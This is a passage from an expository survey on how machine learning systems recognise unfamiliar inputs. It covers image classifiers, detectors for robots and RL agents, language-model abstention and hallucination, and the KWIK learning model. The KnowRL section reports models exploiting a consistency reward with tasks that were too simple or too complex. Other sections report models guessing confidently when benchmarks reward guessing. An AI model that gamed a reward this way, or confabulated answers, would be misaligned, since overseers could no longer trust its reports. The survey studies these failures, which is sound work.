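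A threshold chosen with one set of unfamiliar images can also work less well on another. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* reports a test of a network trained on CIFAR-100, with a threshold chosen using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. The test then replaced CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits. Performance was measured by F1, which is high when the system accepts most familiar images, labels them correctly and accepts little else. The chosen threshold gave an F1 of 0.25. The best threshold for the new test would have given 0.30, but an engineer preparing for unforeseen inputs cannot find it in advance.

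Most of these tests use only new classes, though a robot will also meet familiar objects in poor light. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ImageNet test and counted them as familiar. The softmax score's near AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.61. They regard alarms on such images as mistakes because the object's class hasn't changed. But many of those alarms would be useful to a robot that acts on the label, since the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the original set.

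### Features that do not separate new from old

Detectors may do poorly on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data because the network never learned to tell the two apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The classifier could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

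To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from four ImageNet networks. The training examples came from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and were labelled as such, which real detectors never get. Even so, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the groups better, but the test is still much more favourable than any a real detector faces.

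They also found that irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. When they used unfamiliar examples to select the best directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the test collection. On one network, the best directions for one collection of new classes made the detector worse at recognising textures and nature photographs. An engineer can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

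Using earlier layers of the network partly avoids this problem, because they retain more detail about the image. In a test on CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues added measurements from earlier layers to those from the final feature layer. The far AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90, but the near AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Textures and digits differ from ordinary photographs in their small details, while photographs of different objects often share the same edges and colours.

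### Detecting what is missing

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose a related explanation, that detectors based on logits respond to the absence of familiar features. A forest contains little that resembles a rag, bucket or mop, so all the logits are low and the detector flags it as unfamiliar, even if the network represents nothing about forests.

This would explain why a detector can work well on photographs of single objects but fail in a crowded room. Suppose a cat is sitting beside a bucket. The bucket produces a logit of 10, which gives an energy of about −10, the same as for a bucket alone. The detector responds to the absence of familiar features, and the cat doesn't remove any, so the scene isn't flagged and a robot reaching for the bucket may hit the cat.

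Hassan and colleagues cite evidence that some unfamiliar inputs produce abnormally strong responses, rather than weak ones, in particular parts of the network, which lead to overconfident predictions. ReAct was designed to address this by capping the strong responses. In their tests with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the energy score missed 57% of unfamiliar images without capping and 31% with it. The familiarity hypothesis therefore seems to describe an important mechanism but not the only one.

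### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that scores based on uncertainty don't measure whether an input came from the training distribution. Softmax scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. A half-hidden object that could be a rag or a mop is familiar but ambiguous, so the score raises a false alarm. A cat that looks enough like a rag gets a confident label, so the score misses it. Feature distance has a similar problem, as the test with dogs showed.

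They conclude that the whole approach is misspecified. In their view, ensembles, outlier exposure, larger models and more data don't fix the mismatch, because none of them makes the score measure the right quantity. The benchmark results support a weaker conclusion, because a score can be a useful proxy without measuring exactly the right quantity. The far-OOD results show this, and on CIFAR-10 outlier exposure even reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.95. The argument does establish that nothing in ordinary classifier training ensures that the proxy will work on the next unfamiliar input.

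For a robot, whether the label is wrong may also matter more than whether the input is new. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* treats detecting wrong labels and detecting new inputs as complementary problems and evaluates them jointly, with a separate score and threshold for each. The researchers measured how often accepted answers were wrong, averaged over every level of coverage, the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts. On ImageNet-1K mixed with inputs very different from the training data, adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax reduced this average from 9.8% to 7.7%. With inputs closer to the training data, it fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%. These figures assume the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance.

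### High densities for foreign images

Detectors that model the training images directly and flag improbable ones, instead of relying on a classifier, can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

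One explanation they offer is that the house numbers have similar average pixel values but vary less. The grey-image example in the previous section works the same way, and it extends to a whole collection. Suppose each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 colour values varies independently around the same mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the model has learned this perfectly. In the foreign collection, the standard deviation is 0.5. The average log density is then higher by

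3,072 × (1² − 0.5²) / 2 = 1,152.

Flagging unusually high densities would catch this collection but miss some others. If half of the foreign values had a variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, their average log density would equal that of familiar images.

Another explanation is the design of the models themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) studied normalizing flows, a type of density model, and traced part of the problem to their coupling layers. These can predict pixels from their neighbours without representing what the image shows. Neighbouring pixels are easy to predict in many kinds of image, so a model can assign a high likelihood to an image with unfamiliar content. A better model might reduce this problem, but it wouldn't remove the first one. Zhang and colleagues left density-based methods out of their benchmark, and noted that these methods had not yet worked at the scale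 of ImageNet and were generally less competitive.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier can also become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always happens with ReLU networks.

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. Because there are only finitely many regions, tx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

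f_j(tx) = t·v_j + a_j,

where v_j and a_j are constants. If one label has a larger v than the others, its lead grows in proportion to t, and its softmax probability approaches 1. With two labels, a difference of 0.5 between their v values and equal a values, the confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. Only an exact tie for the largest v would prevent this.

The energy score can fail in the same way. If the largest v is positive, the energy keeps falling as t grows, so the detector treats the input as more and more familiar.

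This result matters most for inputs without a fixed range. A faulty speed sensor, for example, might report a value 50 times higher than any in training. Pixel values have limits, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that such limits rule out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a classifier labels a cat as a rag.

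For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that penalises confidence away from the data. It searches near each sampled point for the input on which the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence there. In their experiments, this greatly reduced confidence far from the data without harming accuracy on the original task.

### When outputs drift towards a constant

In contrast, Kang and colleagues report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions often move towards a fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, and for a network that predicts a quantity by minimizing squared error, it is the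 average of that quantity in the training data.

Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs often match the network's learned patterns poorly and so produce small features. The last layer computes its logits as Wh + b, where h is the list of features, W contains the weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. As h shrinks towards zero, the logits approach b, whatever the input was.

This drift doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, because multiplying an input by a huge number usually makes the features grow, while blurring a photograph may make them shrink. Kang and colleagues observed the drift mainly with high-dimensional inputs such as images, and describe it as a tendency. It shouldn't be expected when an unfamiliar input strongly activates familiar features, as with the dogs that resembled cats or the cat beside a bucket.

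Where it does hold, engineers can use it to make decisions more cautious by choosing training rewards that make the best decision without seeing the input a safe one. Suppose the cleaning robot gains 1 point for handling an object correctly, loses 4 for handling it wrongly and gets 0 for calling a person. If rags, buckets and mops are equally common, a blind guess has an expected reward of 1/3 − 4 × 2/3, or about −2.3, so the best constant decision is to call a person. A network that drifts towards that decision becomes cautious without a separate detector or threshold.

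The training data can undo this. If 90% of the objects are rags, treating everything as a rag has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is better than calling a person. The robot would then put strange objects in the wash by default. Without information about the object, calling a person would be the best choice again only if the penalty for a mistake exceeded 9 points.

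## Do the detectors warn an acting agent in time?

In simulated tests, detectors often warn an acting agent too late to prevent an accident, even when they score unfamiliar moments well above familiar ones. Unlike a photograph, the cleaning robot's view changes while the detector examines it, because the robot keeps moving. If the robot needs half a metre to stop, a correct alarm 20 centimetres from a staircase comes too late to prevent a fall.

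An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, so a detector may pick up a consequence of a fault rather than the fault itself. If a robot's wheel jams, the robot may veer into a corner it never normally visits. A detector that monitors only position will eventually raise an alarm, but perhaps after the robot has already hit something.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A detector can catch a change like the freshly waxed floor by comparing the predicted next state with the actual one. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, do this with a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. They run the trained policy in its familiar environment, record the transitions and train five networks on different random resamples of them. Each network takes the current state and action and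 outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state. For an actual value s′, the training loss is

(log σ²) / 2 + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²),

plus a constant. A network therefore does best by giving a wide spread where outcomes vary and a narrow one where they don't.

During use, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and measures how far each of the 1,000 samples is from the actual next state. It then combines these errors into one score, for example by taking the smallest.

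Suppose the robot brakes and all five networks predict a speed of 0.60 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On a waxed floor the speed is still 0.90. The closest of 1,000 samples would typically be about 0.76, which leaves a clear error of 0.14. On a slightly damp floor the speed is 0.70, and the smallest error will almost certainly be near zero. Haider and colleagues don't expect an alarm for minor changes, because the policy should still work. Even when the change is severe, the detector can't raise an alarm until after the action that reveals it.

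### Patterns over several steps

A small error can matter if it persists. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which distorts every reading in a similar way instead of adding new random noise at each step. They built tests that start with noise that is uncorrelated from one step to the next, then switch to correlated noise of the same magnitude.

In the simplest test, the observation is pure noise, and the change is that neighbouring steps become correlated. A model trained on uncorrelated noise can do no better than predict the average, so its individual errors are as large after the change as before. Single-step errors therefore can't reveal the change, and PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51, almost exactly chance.

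Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each number in the state and computes many statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. The forest splits the training data repeatedly at random values and treats a case as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. DEXTER's AUROC on the same test was 0.89.

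To decide when to raise an alarm, they use Page's method of adding up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the current score and Ā is the average score on familiar data. If Ā is 0.40 and a smudge raises the typical score to 0.45, no single step stands out, but the total grows by about 0.05 per step and reaches a threshold of 1 after 20 steps. They set the threshold to produce an alarm in 1% of familiar episodes. In the noise test, DEXTER raised an alarm after 20 steps on average. PEDM, with the same rule, averaged 200, the value that Nasvytis and colleagues record when an episode ends without an alarm.

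PEDM can detect sudden, severe changes sooner than DEXTER. When a strong external force acted on a cart balancing a pole, PEDM raised an alarm after 1.1 steps on average, while DEXTER averaged 200. With a weak force, DEXTER took 48 steps and PEDM took 127. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with the average of the ten values and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the other nine. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. When correlated noise disturbed the environment's state, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 10 of 12 tests.

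Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why these statistics detect correlated noise, since neither measures correlation directly. A short calculation suggests that correlation still changes both considerably. The similarity measure depends on the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the other nine. If the noise has variance v, this sum averages 18v without correlation, but only about 4v if neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of the ten-step average also rises, from 0.1v to 0.85v. DEEDEE was still much weaker than PEDM on most of the severe changes to a simulated reaching arm, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 against 0.95 to 0.99. AUROC doesn't show how quickly DEEDEE would raise an alarm.

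### Early enough to prevent an accident

Haider and colleagues tested timing directly in 2024 with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They counted an accident if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. In the familiar environment, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and had no accidents. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change.

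They compared three detectors: a nearest-neighbour detector that examines single states, a network that predicts several steps of a sequence, and PEDM. All three did well by the usual measure, which counts every moment in a changed episode as unfamiliar. Their average AUROCs were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, respectively.

To find out when an alarm would have been useful, Haider and colleagues replayed each episode that had an accident from the same starting conditions. They stopped the arm one step before the accident, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping prevented it. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came by the last step at which stopping would help. At the thresholds used, 99% of familiar moments raised no alarm.

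| Change | Successes | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | Nearest neighbours, in time | Sequence network, in time | PEDM, in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
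| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 18% | 32% | 29% |

Averaged over the five changes, the detectors gave a timely alarm for 52%, 55% and 65% of accidents. The accident and success columns overlap because an episode could include both.

With the heavy box, the detectors had little time to give a warning. Stopping early enough would have prevented all 30 accidents, but the detectors received only the positions and movements of the gripper and the box, which the extra weight does not affect until the arm starts to lift. PEDM, which models the response to each action, did much better than the other two detectors but still missed more than half of the accidents. When the box was near the table's edge, a single observation of its position was enough to detect the problem, and the nearest-neighbour detector did best.

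With the moving box, the main limit was the agent's response to a warning, which was to stop. Stopping could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, presumably because the box could slide off the table on its own. The published detection rates are consistent with being percentages of all accidents, including those that stopping could not prevent. If they are, even a perfect detector would have scored only 40% on the moving box, and PEDM's 29% means it caught 20 of the 27 accidents that stopping could have prevented. A different fallback might have prevented more.

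### New but harmless

The three detectors had average false alarm rates of 85%, 84% and 81% in this test. These rates appear to be the share of accident-free changed episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. Such an alarm correctly signals that something is new, but it is a false warning of danger. The rates don't mean that the detectors flagged most familiar episodes.

A better novelty detector would not solve this problem. A perfect one would raise an alarm in all 500 changed episodes, including the 302 that had no accident, so its false alarm rate by this measure would be 100%. It would also interrupt many successful episodes, since the arm completed its task in 285 of the 500. When the box started near the table's edge, 88 of 100 episodes had no accident, and the nearest-neighbour detector raised an alarm in 86% of those 88.

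An accident may be no more likely when a detector raises an alarm than when it doesn't. With the heavy box, PEDM raised a timely alarm in 43% of the episodes with an accident, and an alarm at some point in 56% of the episodes without one. The comparison is a little unfair to PEDM, because it counts late alarms only in the episodes without an accident. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive and not very specific as a safety measure, and that deciding whether a new state is dangerous requires further assumptions about the task. They tested one robot arm and five changes they chose themselves, so the exact rates may not carry over to other robots.

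### Good rankings, late alarms

A detector can also rank abnormal moments above normal ones and still raise its alarm late because of where its threshold is set. Mittag and colleagues found this in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which compares eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent lands a three-engine spacecraft. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps and the fault begins at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

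Detector scores can rise during a normal flight because landing differs from descending, so Mittag and colleagues first had to correct for this. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated the late part of fault-free flights from the early part with an AUROC of 0.81. Comparing scores before and after a fault would have given this detector an average AUROC of 0.90. When they instead compared each faulty moment with the same moment in a fault-free flight, the average fell to 0.54.

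PEDM had the best average AUROC under this stricter comparison (0.874), but took an average of 272 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm. A detector based on time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) and took 49 steps on average. The table gives results for six of the faults. Flights without an alarm count as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Mean delay of that detector | Shortest mean delay of any detector | AUROC of the fastest detector |
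|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Stuck engine | 0.919 | 45 | 32 | 0.889 |
| Motion amplified | 0.927 | 297 | 27 | 0.899 |
| Motion amplified gradually | 0.869 | 326 | 81 | 0.799 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 323 | 73 | 0.533 |
| Motion amplified only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 | 0.470 |

PEDM was the best-ranking detector for the last four faults. Part of its delay comes from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set to the highest score on held-out familiar data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. With 5,000 independent held-out scores, for example, the highest-score rule would give about one false alarm in 5,000 familiar steps, while a 99th-percentile rule would give about 50. But under the highest-score rule, a single odd step in the held-out data can set the threshold too high for most faulty steps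 to reach.

Changing the threshold can't make a detector reliable if its scores barely differ between normal and faulty flights. The fault that was hardest to detect amplified the spacecraft's motion only when its main engine fired, and no detector had an AUROC above 0.636 on it. The fastest detector on this fault had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its earlier alarms were probably false alarms that happened to follow the fault. Smaller faults were also harder to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when the fault amplified all motion by 15%, compared with 0.93 when it amplified all motion by 120%.

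The stuck engine shows how an agent's actions shape the evidence. The best detector for this fault measured only how unusual the spacecraft's state was and had no information about which engine was actually firing. The stuck engine quickly pushed the craft into unusual states, and the detector responded to those. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this result as a diagnosis of the engine.

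The results come from one simple environment, LunarLander, which has eight numbers in each state and four possible actions. Mittag and colleagues tested a single trained policy on 20 flights per fault and scored the flights after they had ended. They did not measure when a crash became inevitable, which may differ between faults, so it is unclear whether an alarm after 272 steps comes in time.

### A guaranteed detection rate

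PEDM's threshold in LunarLander favoured few false alarms over early detection. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, instead aim to guarantee a minimum detection rate. They train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state, given the current one, and use the reconstruction error as the out-of-distribution score.

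They then adapt conformal calibration by collecting reconstruction errors on familiar transitions, sorting them from smallest to largest and setting the threshold a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if none of the five errors is below the threshold. With δ = 0.05, they claim it will detect 95% of unfamiliar transitions.

Because the threshold comes only from familiar data, this claim needs the extra assumption that unfamiliar transitions are at least as hard to reconstruct as familiar ones. A fault can violate that assumption. If the robot's wheels jam and it stands still, its next state is almost the same as its current one and may be unusually easy to reconstruct.

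The guarantee also brings many false alarms. By construction, about 95% of familiar errors lie above the threshold, so a detector with one autoencoder would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. Requiring all five autoencoders to agree would reduce this to 77% if their errors were independent, and by less if their errors were positively correlated. It would also weaken the guarantee, because five errors that each exceed the threshold 95% of the time might all exceed it together only 75% of the time. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they use several autoencoders to reduce false alarms.

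Prashant and colleagues' AUROC results don't depend on this choice of threshold. Across four simulated environments, their detector's overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88. In each environment, it did better than PEDM and DEXTER on average across altered physics and randomly disturbed actions, but DEXTER did better on disturbed actions alone in three of the four. They also report that training the autoencoders to reconstruct the state two steps ahead, instead of one, made detection more accurate but delayed the alarm.

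## Do language models know when to stop or ask?

Language models decline some questions they can't answer, but they still answer many others, and training them to reason has sometimes made this worse. It is hard to say what is out of distribution for them, because their training data include much of the public internet. Almost any topic appears somewhere in those data, and few people can search them to check. New wording is also a poor guide to whether a model can answer. A limerick about a cleaning robot may be new but easy to write, while a question in ordinary words may have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give on a prescription of 5 milligrams per kilogram. The question is ordinary, but it can't be answered because it leaves out the dog's weight.

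A model can also lack the answer to a common type of question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also derive a lower bound on such errors for a model that has only learned to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that appear once estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that never appeared, an idea from Alan Turing. For those questions, the model has learned that a date usually follows but not which one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The bound assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities roughly match the training data.

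Researchers therefore usually test whether a model declines questions it can't answer and tasks it can't do, rather than whether an input resembles the training data.

### Signals of uncertainty

A researcher can ask a model how confident it is, but Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which such stated confidence was of limited use. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported an early, more encouraging result. One of its measures was the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. With the right prompt, these probabilities matched the models' actual accuracy better with larger models.

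Another signal is the probability of the answer. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one, so multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But this can understate the model's confidence when an answer has several wordings. Suppose a model gives "30 September" a probability of 0.40, "September 30" 0.35, "the 30th of September" 0.20 and a different date 0.05. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.40, although the three wordings of that date add up to 0.95.

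Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where p(m) is the total probability of meaning m. In the example, the entropy is 1.74 bits if each wording counts separately and 0.29 bits after grouping. In practice, researchers sample several answers and use the share with each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used the method in 2024 to detect confabulations, which are *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*'s term, too, for answers a model gives without the knowledge to support them, and which often change from one sample to the next.

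DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples, so the method would catch them. It does less well when the sampled answers share a mistake, as the networks in an ensemble can. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten of its answers were 2 or 3. Every answer was wrong, but their entropy is at most 1 bit out of a possible 3.3.

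Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

### Questions without an answer

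AbstentionBench measures how often models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows, while others are matters of opinion or concern events after the model's training. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. For example, "A robot cleans 12 rooms a day. How many does it clean in a week?" would become "How many does it clean in a week?" A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, even if it answers part of the question. Another language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

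The researchers tested 20 models and focused on recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference to recall among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were made from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths, where reasoning training raised accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made its answers more accurate but left abstention the same or worse. The models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they still gave a definite final answer, sometimes because they had invented the missing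 details.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training reward is responsible, because it favours definite, correct answers. Their tests of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from successive training stages, support this. Abstention generally improved in the early stages, except on questions with missing context, and then fell after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models and caused few additional unnecessary abstentions. But the evidence on reasoning comes mainly from two open models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

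In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, none newer than 2025. In one test, they asked each model a difficult question and then asked whether it knew how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which the model's self-assessment matched whether it answered correctly. A high score can be misleading, because a model that gets only 10% of questions right can score 90% by always saying that it doesn't know. Most models did markedly worse than people on the wider groups of tests for metacognition and self-awareness.

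### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because developers choose them by their scores on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

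They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a slip.) An answer that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. This is the same rule as the reject option with a withholding loss of 0.25.

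Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument with 4,326 factual questions and four models released in 2025. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple safeguard, answering twice and abstaining if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

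| Model | Correct, ordinary | Wrong, ordinary | Abstained, ordinary | Correct, safeguard | Wrong, safeguard | Abstained, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

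Without the safeguard, stating the penalty also helped, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1 point. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Better scoring can therefore change which models developers select, but telling current models the penalty for an error doesn't make them judge their answers accurately. Users also rarely state a penalty when they ask a question.

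The blog Live in the Future describes a similar problem with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to the blog, the model answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, the highest score at the time. But when it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate covers every question it failed to answer correctly, it abstained on only about 5% of the test.

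### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train models to express uncertainty. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method in which researchers first sample five answers to each training question from Llama 3.2-3B, a small model. Questions with more right answers get more weight in further training, from 1/6 for none right to 1 for all five. If all five are wrong, the researchers add a marker meaning "I don't know" after the correct answer in the training data. The model thus learns to answer first and then flag the answer as doubtful.

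The researchers trained separate models on three collections of questions and also tested the method on two others not used for training. The last column of the table is calculated from the other published figures.

| Test questions | Answers correct | Correct answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, used in training | 30% | 11% | 92% | 56% |
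| MedQA, used in training | 19% | 22% | 91% | 51% |
| SciQ, used in training | 63% | 4% | 78% | 22% |
| RefuNQ, new | 22% | 20% | 91% | 55% |
| SelfAware, new | 31% | 17% | 88% | 54% |

The flags worked about as well on the new collections as on HaluEval and MedQA, so the skill transferred. But nearly half of the wrong answers on the new collections had no flag. Flagging answers at random would give 78% on RefuNQ, which makes the 91% there less impressive. Accuracy was only slightly lower than after ordinary training, averaging 37% rather than 38% on the three training collections. All five collections contain short-answer questions, so these results don't show whether the skill would transfer to an agent that has to decide whether to run a command.

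In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to teach two small models which tasks they can do. Each model invents tasks and judges eight times whether it could do each one. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. On a separate test of answerable and unanswerable questions, the F1 score rose from 56% to 63% for one model and from 62% to 68% for the other. The reward measures consistency, so a model that judged every task feasible would earn the maximum. Kale and Dhami found the models exploiting the reward with tasks that were too simple or too complex, and added filters to remove such tasks.

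### When coding agents ask

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including use of Claude Code, a programming agent. One analysis covered 500,000 Claude Code sessions, according to the figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. As tasks grew more complex, the agent asked for clarification more often and users interrupted it more often, but the agent's requests increased faster. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

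These requests could be especially useful where people check less of the agent's work. In Anthropic's data on other agents built with its models, 87% of tool calls on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

The reasons for the pauses suggest that only some of them reflect the agent recognising its own uncertainty, though Cosmic interprets the pauses that way. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the pauses, gathered diagnostic information in 21% and clarified vague requests in 13%. An agent can offer a choice because the decision depends on the user's preferences, even when it understands every option.

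The results also relate pauses to complexity, which is different from risk. Deleting the only copy of a database may take one short command, while reorganising a large program in a test copy is complex but easy to undo. An agent that paused only for complex work would delete the database without asking. Because the study counted only the pauses that occurred, its figures can't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

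## Can a learner guarantee that it knows what it does not know?

A learner can guarantee that it recognizes what it does not know if its list of candidate rules includes the true one. It keeps the rules that fit everything it has observed, predicts when they all agree, and outputs "I don't know" when they don't. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized this idea as the KWIK model. The guarantee can require a huge number of abstentions, and it fails if the true rule isn't on the list.

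### The KWIK model

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate rules for turning inputs into outputs. The model assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule h* belongs to H. The learner also has an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an input x.
2. The learner predicts an output or answers "I don't know".
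3. A prediction must be within ε of the true output h*(x). A single prediction outside this range makes the whole run a failure.
4. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the true output, sometimes with random noise added.

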